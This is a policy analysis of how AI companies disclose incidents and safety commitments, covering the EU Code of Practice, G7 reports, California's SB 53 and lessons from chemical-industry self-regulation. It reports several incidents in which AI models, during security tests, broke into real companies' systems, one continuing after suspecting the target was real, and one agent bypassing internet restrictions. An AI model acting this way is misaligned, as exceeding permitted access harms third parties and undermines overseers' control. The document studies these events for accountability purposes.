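Fortune (2026) reports that this disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic checked 141,006 test runs, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, and found six, across three incidents, in which a model had gained access to real systems. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, the earliest incident was in April, the review began on 23 July, and Anthropic had identified all three incidents by the next day. It notified the organisations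 on 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July.

Google took much longer. Its Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a security test in May, and Irregular, the firm that ran the test, told Google at the end of July. Google said nothing publicly until The Wall Street Journal asked about the incidents in September, according to Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026).

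Meta's dates are the least clear. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Irregular informed all affected developers in late July and that Meta disclosed its incident before Google. Meta said its model had not escaped a secure test environment or carried out an advanced cyberattack.

| Company | Incident | Company learned | Company told the public | Time from learning to telling | Did a press inquiry or report come first? |
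|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July | 1 day | No, but Hugging Face had announced the breach |
| Anthropic | April at the earliest | 23–24 July | 30 July | 6–7 days | No |
| Google | May | End of July | 18 September | About 7 weeks | Yes |
| Meta | Date unclear | By late July | Before 18 September | Date unclear | Unclear |

Anthropic looks much faster than Google when disclosure is timed from the date a company learned of an incident. The difference is smaller when it is timed from the incidents themselves, because Anthropic took three to four months from its earliest incident and Google took about four. Anthropic published what it found quickly but had failed to notice it for months. Readers need both figures, because timing disclosure only from when a company learns of an incident can make companies that don't look for incidents seem faster.

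OpenAI's single day is also a poor guide to how it disclosed everything it knew. On 16 September it published a new framework for reporting incidents and six previously undisclosed examples of misaligned model behaviour. Four days later one of its research models reached the internet from a training run. OpenAI had reported this by 25 September, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It published another account on 23 October, which no third party had verified, according to the Japanese newsletter FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース11選* (2026).

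Anthropic later reported a fourth incident, after one of its researchers resigned over safety concerns. ETV Bharat reports the order of events but doesn't explain the timing, so the resignation may be unrelated to the disclosure.

### Google's reasons for silence

Google said the incidents did not warrant public disclosure because they caused no harm and its model had stopped each time. It compared them to a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its systems. Google had also notified the authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*.

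The difference in the models' conduct is relevant, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 carried on after suspecting that it had reached a real company, so Anthropic arguably had a more serious incident to report. The comparison with a bug bounty is a much weaker argument, because a company that offers a bounty invites people to test its systems, and these three companies had not done so. Jack Cable, who runs the AI security startup Corridor, told the newspaper that the underlying problem was models exceeding their limits and carrying out real attacks.

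Under Google's argument, the public also has to depend on Google's own judgment of what is harmless. Other developers and their customers had an interest in knowing that a third company's model had done this in tests run by the same firm, even if each incident was minor. Anthropic had publicly encouraged other AI developers to review their tests at about the time Google received its warning.

### What membership can explain

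All four companies in the table belong to the Forum, so membership can't explain why one took a day to disclose and another took seven weeks. It might still explain something they have in common, such as a willingness to admit incidents eventually. Testing that would require dates for similar incidents at companies outside the Forum, and none are available. xAI or Mistral may have had no such incidents, or may have had some and not disclosed them.

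The Forum's agreement covers information of this kind, including models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and act autonomously. Members may have warned one another privately, but the known warnings came through other channels. Anthropic began its review after OpenAI's public disclosure, and Google heard from Irregular. In Anthropic's case, public disclosure served the purpose of private sharing within two days. A private warning could hardly have come much sooner, because OpenAI had identified its own agents only the day before its disclosure.

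*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, lists how the public learned of the year's incidents: from independent research, AI companies, the companies that their agents had breached, and government evaluators. Californian officials said that state law did not require the Hugging Face breach to be reported because it fell below the threshold.

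A better explanation for the different delays may be how many outsiders already knew. Hugging Face had announced its breach before OpenAI said anything publicly. Anthropic had informed three organisations and its testing partner three days before it published, so the news could have come out even if Anthropic had stayed silent. Google may have expected its incidents to stay private, and confirmed them the same week a newspaper asked about them. This explanation fits the dates, but the dates don't show what any of the companies would have done if no outsiders had known.

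The companies' own promises also fit the order, at least for the three with known dates. SaferAI rated Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises to report publicly on risks well above Google's. The transparency index fits less well because it ranks Google above OpenAI. But with only three companies, any rating that put Google last would have seemed to predict the order, and a random ranking would put Google last one time in three.

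## The EU Code of Practice and other reporting schemes close to law

A company that offers general-purpose models in Europe must obey the AI Act even if it refuses to sign the EU's Code of Practice. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it must then show compliance in some other way. The Frontier Model Forum's obligations, by contrast, apply only to its members.

Companies have an incentive to sign the code because signing makes a legal duty easier to meet. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that they could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.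 Given these pressures and benefits, a signature is better evidence of a company's legal strategy than of its willingness to inform the public.

### Who signed what

The code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters offer every provider of a general-purpose model a way to meet its duties under Article 53 of the Act. The safety and security chapter concerns only the few most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk". Article 55 sets extra duties for providers of these models.

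Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 signatories on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties took effect. An earlier version of the European Commission's list has 28 names and the current one has 21. The current version omits eight of the earlier names, including Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing, without explanation, and adds AI Studio Delta. None of the eight appears in the transparency index or the AI Safety Index. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer are on both versions.

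xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. It therefore left out the chapter closest to what the transparency index measures.

Meta refused to sign any of the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Future of Life Institute found no public position on the code from Alibaba, DeepSeek or Z.ai. AI21 Labs and Midjourney had not signed when the 2025 transparency index came out.

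### What reaches the public

Most of the information that the code calls for goes to regulators or business customers.

| Information | Who receives it |
|---|---|
| Documentation of the model | The EU's AI Office and companies that build on the model |
| Summary of the training data | The public |
| Copyright policy | The code encourages companies to publish a summary |
| How the company intends a systemic-risk model to behave, including its system prompt | The AI Office |
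| Serious incidents | The authorities, within 2 to 15 days depending on severity |

The duty to publish a summary of training data comes from the Act, so it applies to Meta as well as Google. Signatories are only "encouraged to consider" publishing the rest of the documentation. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, argues that the code should require public reporting, because people outside government also need the information to take part in decisions about how companies use data.

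A regulator may therefore have far more information about a company than is available to an outside index. Google and Mistral publish neither a system prompt nor a detailed specification of how their models should behave, but as signatories of the Code, both have agreed to give these to the regulator for any model with systemic risk. They would get no credit for doing so in an index that scores only public information.

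The code requires incident reports to cover the timeline, the harm, the model's role, the root cause and any corrective action. Companies must update the reports every four weeks until they resolve the problem. If companies follow these rules, the AI Office will have much better information about incidents than anyone outside it.

### The signatories' lead

The code's signatories scored 11.2 points higher on average than other companies in the 2025 transparency index. The size of that gap depends partly on counting xAI as a signatory and including IBM.

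| How xAI counts | Signatories | Signatories without IBM | Non-signatories | Gap | Gap without IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a signatory | 45.0 (8 companies) | 37.9 (7) | 33.8 (5) | 11.2 | 4.1 |
| Left out | 49.4 (7) | 41.8 (6) | 33.8 (5) | 15.6 | 8.0 |
| As a non-signatory | 49.4 (7) | 41.8 (6) | 30.5 (6) | 18.9 | 11.3 |

The last row best fits a question about disclosure, because xAI did not sign the Transparency chapter. Chance alone would produce a gap in the signatories' favour at least as large as the one in that row about one time in 12. If xAI is counted as a signatory, the corresponding probability is more than one in five.

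Leaving out only IBM is also a little unfair to the signatories, because IBM raises the signatories' average and AI21 Labs raises the other group's. Without either company, and with xAI counted as a signatory, the gap is 12.1 points, slightly more than the original figure.

Wan and colleagues found that most of the signatories' lead comes from downstream topics, which concern how people use a model and how the company handles the effects. Their published results by topic cover 89 of the 100 indicators. The averages below count xAI as a signatory.

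| Subject | Indicators | Signatories | Non-signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources and properties of training data | 17 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| Computing power | 9 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| The model itself | 30 | 14.4 | 12.8 |
| Use, monitoring, policies and protections | 33 | 19.0 | 11.6 |

With IBM excluded, signatories still lead non-signatories on downstream disclosure, by 17.4 points to 11.6, but they trail on training data, by 2.7 to 4.4. Signing the code is therefore some indication of how much a company discloses about its usage policies, but almost none of how much it discloses about what went into its models.

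Location could explain part of the pattern. None of the three companies based outside Europe and the United States signed, and Wan and colleagues warn that their searches may have missed non-English material on the same downstream topics, although a Chinese speaker on the team did an extra search to reduce this risk. But among the nine American companies, the two that signed nothing, Meta and Midjourney, averaged 22.5 points, compared with 48.9 for the other seven. Language cannot explain that difference, though the lower average covers only two companies.

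Rishi Bommasani, who leads the index, was also one of the 13 independent experts who wrote the code. Wan and colleagues chose their questions before the code was final and aligned some of them with the EU's template for training-data summaries, so the index may be closer to European ideas of good disclosure than an index built elsewhere would be. Any such closeness has not visibly helped signatories on training data, where the alignment was deliberate.

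### Mistral

Mistral is the only EU-based company that the transparency index scored, and it got the lowest score of any company that signed the whole code. It scored 18, which is 27 points below the signatories' average of 45.

Mistral earned none of the 34 points for model inputs, 6 of the 30 for the model itself and 12 of the 36 for downstream subjects, for a total of 18. It earned no points on risks. The Future of Life Institute then placed it last of nine companies in the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, with a score of 0.33 out of 4.3. The institute found no public commitment to notify governments of serious incidents, no public incident reports and no agreement to share information with other developers.

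Mistral's transparency score may be too low because the company did not write its own report and public material about it was hard to find. Wan and colleagues used an AI agent that found information on 12 downstream indicators that their own search had missed, but the final score already reflects those findings. DeepSeek, which scored 32, did not write a report either, but it did respond to its draft scores. Of the six companies without their own reports, Wan and colleagues name only DeepSeek and Anthropic as having responded.

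Timing is a better excuse for Mistral's score on the transparency index than for its score on the safety index. Researchers chose which Mistral model to score for the transparency index in May 2025, two months before the code appeared. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence for the safety index until June 2026, ten months after the AI Act's duties began, and still found no published safety framework from Mistral.

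Mistral could have complied fully with the code during those ten months, because companies can send a framework or a model's documentation to the AI Office without publishing it. Its low scores therefore show that the code's requirements differ from the two indices' scoring criteria, not that Mistral broke the code. Only its Seoul promise required it to publish a framework.

Mistral also had to comply with the Act whatever it thought of the code. As a European company it could hardly avoid the European market, so signing gave it a simpler route to compliance with little extra burden. Answering detailed questions in public would have been a greater burden, and Mistral repeatedly chose not to do it. It wrote no report for the transparency index, filed no report under the G7's Hiroshima process and did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey.

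Unlike Mistral, Meta rejected the code, but it published a safety framework, answered the institute's survey and wrote a report for the transparency index. It scored 31 for transparency and got a D+ for safety, both poor results but better than Mistral's. Ranking the two companies by their response to the code would have put them in the wrong order.

### The G7 questionnaire

The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* invites organisations to report how they follow the code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima process. The code has 11 actions, on subjects such as risk assessment, incident reporting and information sharing.

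Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese technology companies pledged to take part before the first round began, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, records that the first 19 responses came out in April 2025. There were 20 by September, and the OECD now counts 25 responses in the first round.

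Few of these organisations develop large models. The OECD (2025) lists technology and telecommunications companies as well as advisory, research and educational institutions. Of the nine companies in the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had filed reports. Meta, xAI and Mistral, which are based in G7 countries, had not.

The main analysis of the answers is Perset and Fialho Esposito's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, published by the OECD in September 2025. It covers 20 submissions and finds that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing and AI tools that help people understand how models behave. MLex's *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says* (2025) reports that larger developers had more advanced systems for assessing risks to society as a whole,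 while smaller ones concentrated on specific risks and told clients about them directly in contracts.

The finding about contracts is consistent with the idea that AI21 Labs and Amazon scored low in the 2023 transparency index partly because companies that sell to businesses inform their customers privately.

The G7 reports are hard to compare. *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (Hersey, 2025) found that the answers varied widely, partly because the reporting tool was unstructured. The OECD calls the framework standardised because everyone gets the same questions, but one company can answer a question about testing with a general description of its approach, and another with specific methods and results. Readers cannot tell whether the first company does less testing or wrote less about it.

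No one certifies the answers either. The OECD lists participants under the Hiroshima brand but says that this is not an endorsement. When a report describes sophisticated methods, the description is therefore the company's own, and the 2025 analysis has the same weakness. Participants told the OECD that preparing a report had helped them coordinate internally, so reporting may have some value even if few outsiders read the reports.

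Despite these limits, filing a report was associated with higher transparency scores. The comparison below covers the eight companies in both the transparency index and the AI Safety Index.

| Signal | Average transparency score, yes | Average transparency score, no | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed a G7 report | 40.7 (3 companies) | 24.2 (5) | 16 |
| Answered the Future of Life Institute's survey | 38.3 (4) | 22.5 (4) | 16 |
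| Signed the whole EU code | 35.0 (4) | 25.8 (4) | 9 |

Answering questions in a G7 report looks like a better guide to disclosure than signing the EU code, but the G7 and EU rows differ only because Mistral signed the code without filing a report. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did all three things. The three companies that filed are the better half of this group, but they aren't unusually open, since they scored almost exactly the average for all 13 companies in the index.

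A second version of the framework is meant to attract more kinds of organisation, including those that only use AI systems. The next analysis will use submissions received by 1 September 2026. Wider participation will make the reports harder to compare unless the answers also become more uniform.

### Compulsory disclosure in California and Europe

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, made some of these voluntary practices mandatory. Large developers of frontier models must publish a safety framework, which was previously voluntary. Developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it, and report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the law protects employees who work on such incidents if they report serious dangers to the authorities.

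Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation and says only the state's Attorney General can seek it. That is a small sum for the largest developers. The ban on misleading statements about compliance may matter more, because it makes claims that companies used to make freely legally risky.

The European duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. From that date it can request information, demand access to a model or order its recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

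As these deadlines approached, companies published more. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all issued or updated fuller safety frameworks. In February 2026, Anthropic added a separate compliance document that describes how staff decide whether an event is serious enough to report under the Californian and European rules. Meta promised in its new framework to publish a specification of how its models should behave, but had not done so when the institute finished collecting evidence.

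The law appears to have influenced which subjects companies cover. Wan and colleagues note that Google added harmful manipulation, one of the systemic risks named in the EU code, to its framework. The law had less visible effect on how firm the promises were. The institute's reviewers still found frameworks without measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who makes decisions. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of an incident, although SB 53 already required it to report the most serious ones.

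#### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking it. The complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and treated as a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

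According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. OpenAI said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long periods without human help. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intention in the model's safety report.

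OpenAI may have meant this all along, but it published the clarification only when it released the model that the stricter reading would have affected. Someone who had relied on the framework before then could reasonably have expected the safeguards. The case also shows why precise wording matters more under SB 53, since the meaning of an ambiguous promise can now determine whether a company has broken the law.

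The accusation is not a legal finding, and neither California nor the European Commission seems to have announced a penalty against a frontier developer by early December 2026. The lack of penalties is weak evidence of compliance so soon after the rules took effect, particularly in Europe, where the Commission had been able to penalize developers for only four months.

#### Incidents below the legal threshold

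The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 did not trigger SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Nor did the similar incidents that Anthropic and Meta disclosed soon afterwards. The law's definition of a critical safety incident explains why. It covers:

- unauthorised access to model weights that leads to death or injury;
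- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real;
- loss of control over a model that leads to death or injury;
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk.

An agent that breaks into another company's systems without injuring anyone does not obviously meet any of these conditions. OpenAI later asked California to toughen the law.

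If the July attack had qualified, OpenAI would have had 15 days from discovery to report it to the state, or 24 hours if it had posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, shortens the general deadline to 72 hours but defines critical incidents in the same way, so it would not have covered the attack either.

China also has compulsory reporting, but its rules address information control rather than catastrophic risk. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to remove unlawful content and to report both that content and misuse by users to the authorities. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai may therefore tell their government a good deal that does not appear in a Western index.

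#### What a voluntary signal is worth under these laws

Once the law requires every large developer to publish a safety framework, having one no longer distinguishes companies that want to be open from those that are only complying. Before SB 53, only 12 of the 20 companies that promised a framework in Seoul had published one, so publication was informative. For companies the law covers, readers now have to look at the content, such as whether a framework has measurable thresholds.

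The legal minimum leaves companies plenty of room to differ in how they disclose incidents. With SB 53 in force, OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack a day after tracing it, while Google waited about seven weeks to confirm its own incidents. In these cases, voluntary disclosure was more informative than compliance because the companies chose what to reveal, and nobody could attribute their choices to a legal deadline.

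Training data will provide a clearer test. In 2025, eight of the 13 companies in the transparency index disclosed nothing about the size, languages or subject matter of their training data, and gave outsiders no way to examine or reproduce it. Wan and colleagues expect the EU's compulsory summaries to raise scores in later editions. Signatories and non-signatories must publish the same summary, so a rise in both groups would be evidence that the law worked, but it would not make a signature a better predictor of what a company discloses about its data. Companies could still differ by publishing more than the template requires, as IBM did before the summaries became compulsory.

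## When a voluntary signal is informative, and the record of other industries

A signature on an AI safety commitment has so far been an uneven guide to what the company discloses. The case for expecting it to be a good guide has four premises:

1. Signing costs more for a company that does not mean it.
2. Serious companies therefore sign more often.
3. Seriousness shows in what a company publishes.
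4. Outsiders can observe the difference.

Even if every premise is largely true, the prediction can be weak. Suppose that signing correlates at 0.6 with seriousness, seriousness at 0.6 with actual disclosure, and actual disclosure at 0.8 with an index's score. If nothing else connects signing to the score, their correlation is only 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 0.29.

A promise to publish a particular document by a known date is hard to fake, because anyone can see whether the document exists. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch called the Seoul promise more real than almost any other kind of commitment. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute thinks that companies care about public grades. If so, breaking a promise would hurt them, but eight of the 20 Seoul signatories broke theirs without visible consequences. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI also suggest that companies far from the frontier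 find it easier to make bold promises. If so, the boldness of a promise may reflect a company's distance from the frontier more than its intention to follow through.

**Selection.** The Frontier Model Forum admits companies on the assumption that they can prove they are serious, for example by showing that their safety assessments could delay a release. The three companies with the best grades in the AI Safety Index have also signed the most commitments. But a company with a bad record has more to gain from a good label. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists this problem, adverse selection, among the main challenges to self-regulation. Nash found that American trade associations imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and government thought unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. Companies also stay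 out of commitments for reasons unrelated to safety. Meta's Joel Kaplan rejected the EU code on legal grounds, and the Chinese developers are not based in G7 countries.

**Publication.** Wan and colleagues attribute differences in disclosure mainly to companies' priorities, which is close to saying that companies that take safety seriously disclose more. But the priority behind disclosure may be customers rather than safety. A company that cares about safety may also prefer to share information privately, as Forum members do when they exchange jailbreaks and as Google did when it notified the authorities of its model's intrusions.

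By grading reports on biological risk, Reed and colleagues showed that outsiders can judge a disclosure in detail and give reasons that others can dispute. The Future of Life Institute is less confident, because it cannot verify companies' reports and has trouble distinguishing poor disclosure from poor practice.

Most of the disagreement, including the Future of Life Institute's distrust of stated commitments, is about how much a company would lose by breaking a promise. If it would lose little, that undermines the other premises too.

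### Costly signals

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence explained how a signal can be informative. An employer cannot see how productive an applicant will be but can see a degree. Even if the degree teaches nothing useful, it can identify productive applicants, as long as they need less money or effort to get it than other people do. If everyone needed the same amount, the degree would not identify them, even if that amount were large.

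The same reasoning applies to a safety pledge. In this invented example, customers will pay a company 10 more if they believe it is serious about safety. Keeping the pledge costs a serious company 4, because it already does most of the testing, and costs an unserious company 14.

| Choice | Serious company | Unserious company |
|---|---|---|
| Does not sign | 0 | 0 |
| Signs and keeps the pledge | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 14 = −4 |
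| Signs and ignores it, and nobody checks | 10 | 10 |
| Signs and ignores it, with a one in two chance of a penalty of 30 | 10 − 15 = −5 | 10 − 15 = −5 |

With checks and penalties, only serious companies gain from signing, so a signature is informative. Without them, unserious companies sign too. Customers eventually notice and pay only what the average signatory is worth to them. If four companies in ten are serious, a signature is then worth 4, which just covers a serious company's cost of keeping the pledge, while an unserious company gets 4 without keeping it.

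A membership fee does not solve this problem if every company pays the same amount. With a fee of 5 and no checks, an unserious company that ignores the pledge would gain 5, while a serious company that keeps it would gain 1. The Forum also requires that safety assessments be able to delay a release. If someone tests whether applicants meet that condition, it is therefore stronger evidence of seriousness than the fees.

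To deter pretending, the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught has to exceed the benefit of pretending. In the example, a penalty of 30 is enough if the chance is above one in three, but a penalty of 12 requires a chance above 83%. California's fine of up to $1 million per violation would not deter a false promise worth more than $1 million to a company, even if the state caught it every time, unless the company also expected enough damage to its reputation to make up the difference.

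A signal can be useful even if it separates serious companies from unserious ones imperfectly, and it becomes more useful as fewer unserious companies sign. Suppose that four of ten companies are serious and that three of those four sign. If three of the six unserious companies also sign, a signatory has a 50% chance of being serious, only slightly better than the 40% chance for a company picked at random. If only one of the six signs, a signatory has a 75% chance of being serious.

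### When silence is bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately described conditions under which companies would disclose everything voluntarily, so readers would not need pledges. Grossman's paper was *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom's was *Good News and Bad News*.

Suppose five companies' models resist 100%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of attempts to misuse them. Each company knows its own figure and can prove it at no cost. If all five stay silent, readers assume each company's figure is the average, 60%.

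- The companies at 100% and 80% publish, because readers are underrating them.
- The average of the silent companies falls to 40%, so the company at 60% publishes.
- The average falls to 30%, so the company at 40% publishes.
- Only the company at 20% is left, and readers who have followed the reasoning know what its silence means.

Economists call this process unravelling. It stops early if disclosure is costly, as Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) shows. If publishing hurts each company as much as losing 25 percentage points would, perhaps because competitors learn from it, the companies at 100% and 80% still publish. The company at 60% stays silent, because publishing would leave it with the equivalent of 35%, while readers assume 40% for the three silent companies. Readers then cannot tell a mediocre model from a bad one.

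Unravelling fails completely if readers cannot verify claims. Every company, including the one at 20%, can then claim 100%, so readers learn nothing from the figure. Unravelling also fails if readers are unsure whether a company has the information, because a company with a bad result can then pass for one that never ran the test.

All three failures occur in AI. Developers say that figures on computing power would help their competitors, so silence about them is weak evidence of anything bad. An omission is harder to excuse when disclosure has almost no downside, as when Google left already published human scores out of its report on biological risk. Few outsiders can rerun a developer's risk tests. Until xAI published its model card for Grok 4, the public had only an adviser's word that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities.

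Unravelling requires readers to think worse of companies that say nothing, but readers can instead penalise a company for the information it discloses. The Future of Life Institute criticised OpenAI for what it disclosed about the timing of external tests, while companies that said nothing escaped criticism. An index can counter this by giving silence the worst grade that the facts allow, as the transparency index in effect does by awarding no point for a blank answer.

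### Responsible Care

Other industries have much longer records of voluntary commitments. The most closely studied programme is Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry's trade association adopted in 1989. Public opinion of the industry had collapsed after a series of accidents, including one at Bhopal, India, that killed thousands of people. All members had to accept ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

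The codes specified procedures but not how far companies had to cut pollution. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. A member of the association's board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so for that reason when King and Lenox (2000) examined the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

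King and Lenox's study used a government register in which American factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals. It covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with those expected for its size and type of production.

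Firms were more likely to be members if they polluted more than their peers, were large, or had well-known names. Membership was therefore a sign that a company had more to protect, including, in some cases, more pollution to hide.

Members did not improve faster after joining either. Before 1990, the association's members cut their emissions at about the same rate as other firms. From 1990, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and about 2 points among members. Members' slower progress was no longer statistically significant in a stricter test that followed changes within each firm. The study is therefore stronger evidence that members did no better than other firms than it is that they did worse.

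King and Lenox offer two explanations for why a firm might join a voluntary program and then do little. Membership works as insurance, because after an accident the firm can point out that it followed accepted practice. It also works as a "smoke screen", because a common standard makes firms look alike. Without one, firms would respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could learn from the differences.

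Another, more innocent explanation for part of the result is that members may have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were. AI incident reporting has a similar problem, because a developer that never looks for incidents will have none to report.

### ISO 14001 and the UN Global Compact

The voluntary standard ISO 14001 has a better record. It requires a factory to set up a system for managing its effects on the environment and a plan for correcting problems. A factory may declare its own compliance, but the standard's sponsor strongly encourages certification by an outside auditor, which involves annual audits. Setting up and auditing the system costs from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per factory, and an American official put the cost for large plants at about $1 million.

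In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) tested whether certified plants obeyed the law more. Of the 3,709 American plants in the study, 151 were certified by the end of 2001. After adjusting for the plants' earlier records and for which plants tend to seek certification, they estimated that certification cut the share of time a plant spent violating air pollution law by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year.

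That estimate depends heavily on the adjustment. Without it, certified plants spent an average of 11.4% of the time in breach and other plants 12.5%, a difference of only about four days a year. The researchers had reason to adjust, because plants that were never or always in breach were unlikely to seek certification, and those in between were the most likely to.

The same researchers' *Covenants with weak swords* (2005) found that, in a sample of more than 3,000 plants, certified plants also cut their emissions more than others. In *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law* (2014), they found that the effectiveness of ISO 14001 depends on how strict a country's regulations are. The standard therefore seems to complement the law, and there is little reason to expect the same results where the law is weak.

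The UN Global Compact asks much less of its members. A company joins when its chief executive signs a letter supporting ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. It then reports on its progress each year, and nobody verifies the reports. For most of the period researchers have studied, a company could go four years without reporting before the Compact removed it.

Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, followed 2,950 American companies from 2000 to 2010, of which only 42 were members of the UN Global Compact. They used commercial ratings that list strengths, such as a recycling programme or a human rights policy, separately from concerns, such as hazardous waste or labour abuses by suppliers. Joining was associated with increases of about 1.5 standard deviations in strengths and 0.7 in concerns, relative to changes at other companies over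 the same years.

The result held when Berliner and Prakash compared members only with companies of similar size and profits, although the effects shrank by about a third. Membership may also attract attention, which would lead raters to notice more strengths as well as more concerns. When they tried to correct for this, the rise in concerns became smaller and less certain. The finding that membership made companies worse is fragile because it rests on 42 members, but there is still no sign that membership made them better at anything expensive.

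The ratings score environmental strengths and concerns separately. Earlier research that Berliner and Prakash cite found that the concerns correlated with a company's past and future pollution, while the strengths did not. A published AI safety framework resembles a strength, and an incident or a failed outside test resembles a concern. If the same pattern holds for AI, readers should give more weight to what has gone wrong at a company than to how many policies it has.

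### Do cleaner companies disclose more?

These studies measured pollution and compliance, not whether a company's seriousness shows in what it publishes. Two well-known studies of American companies had opposite findings on that question.

Dennis Patten's *The relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure* (2002) compared 131 companies' toxic releases in 1988, adjusted for company size, with what they wrote about the environment in their 1990 annual reports. Companies that polluted more relative to their size wrote more about the environment. This fits the theory that companies use disclosure to defend themselves when the public has reason to distrust them.

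In *Revisiting the relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure* (2008), Peter Clarkson and three colleagues studied 191 companies in five of the most polluting industries. They found that cleaner companies disclosed more, as Grossman's and Milgrom's reasoning suggests.

The studies counted different things. Patten examined annual reports, in which companies had to disclose some environmental matters, such as certain liabilities, that mostly affect polluters. Clarkson and colleagues examined voluntary disclosures in environmental reports and on websites, and gave most weight to hard information such as emissions figures, which a heavy polluter cannot easily imitate. They also found that companies whose reputations were threatened made more soft claims about their commitment to the environment. The two results are compatible because the amount a company writes may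 reflect the pressure it is under, while specific, checkable figures are better evidence of good performance.

Counting pages or keywords in AI documents would probably repeat Patten's result, since the developers under the most scrutiny have the most reason to write about safety. Measures such as STREAM, the checklist for reports on biological risk, are closer to Clarkson's approach because they check whether a report includes comparisons, uncertainty and methods.

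### Why ratings disagree

Investors have a similar problem with ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) records. Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six raters in *Aggregate Confusion* (2022) and found that correlations between pairs of raters averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. They divided the disagreement into three sources.

| Source of disagreement | Share | Meaning | A similar case in AI |
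|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 56% | Raters assess the same subject with different indicators | IBM got zero for red-teaming in a search of its public documents, but nearly full marks on safety with its own report |
| Scope | 38% | Raters cover different subjects | OpenAI came first on the White House commitments, which include nothing on computing power, and below average on the transparency index |
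| Weight | 6% | Raters give the same subjects different importance | The transparency index gives data and computing power 29 of its 100 points |

Arguments about AI indices often concern weights, which contributed least to disagreement between ESG ratings. When two indices disagree about a company, a reader can start by comparing the evidence each one accepted. Berg and colleagues also found that a rater who scores a company highly on one subject tends to score it highly on others. The AI Safety Index could show the same effect, because a reviewer may grade one company in several domains.

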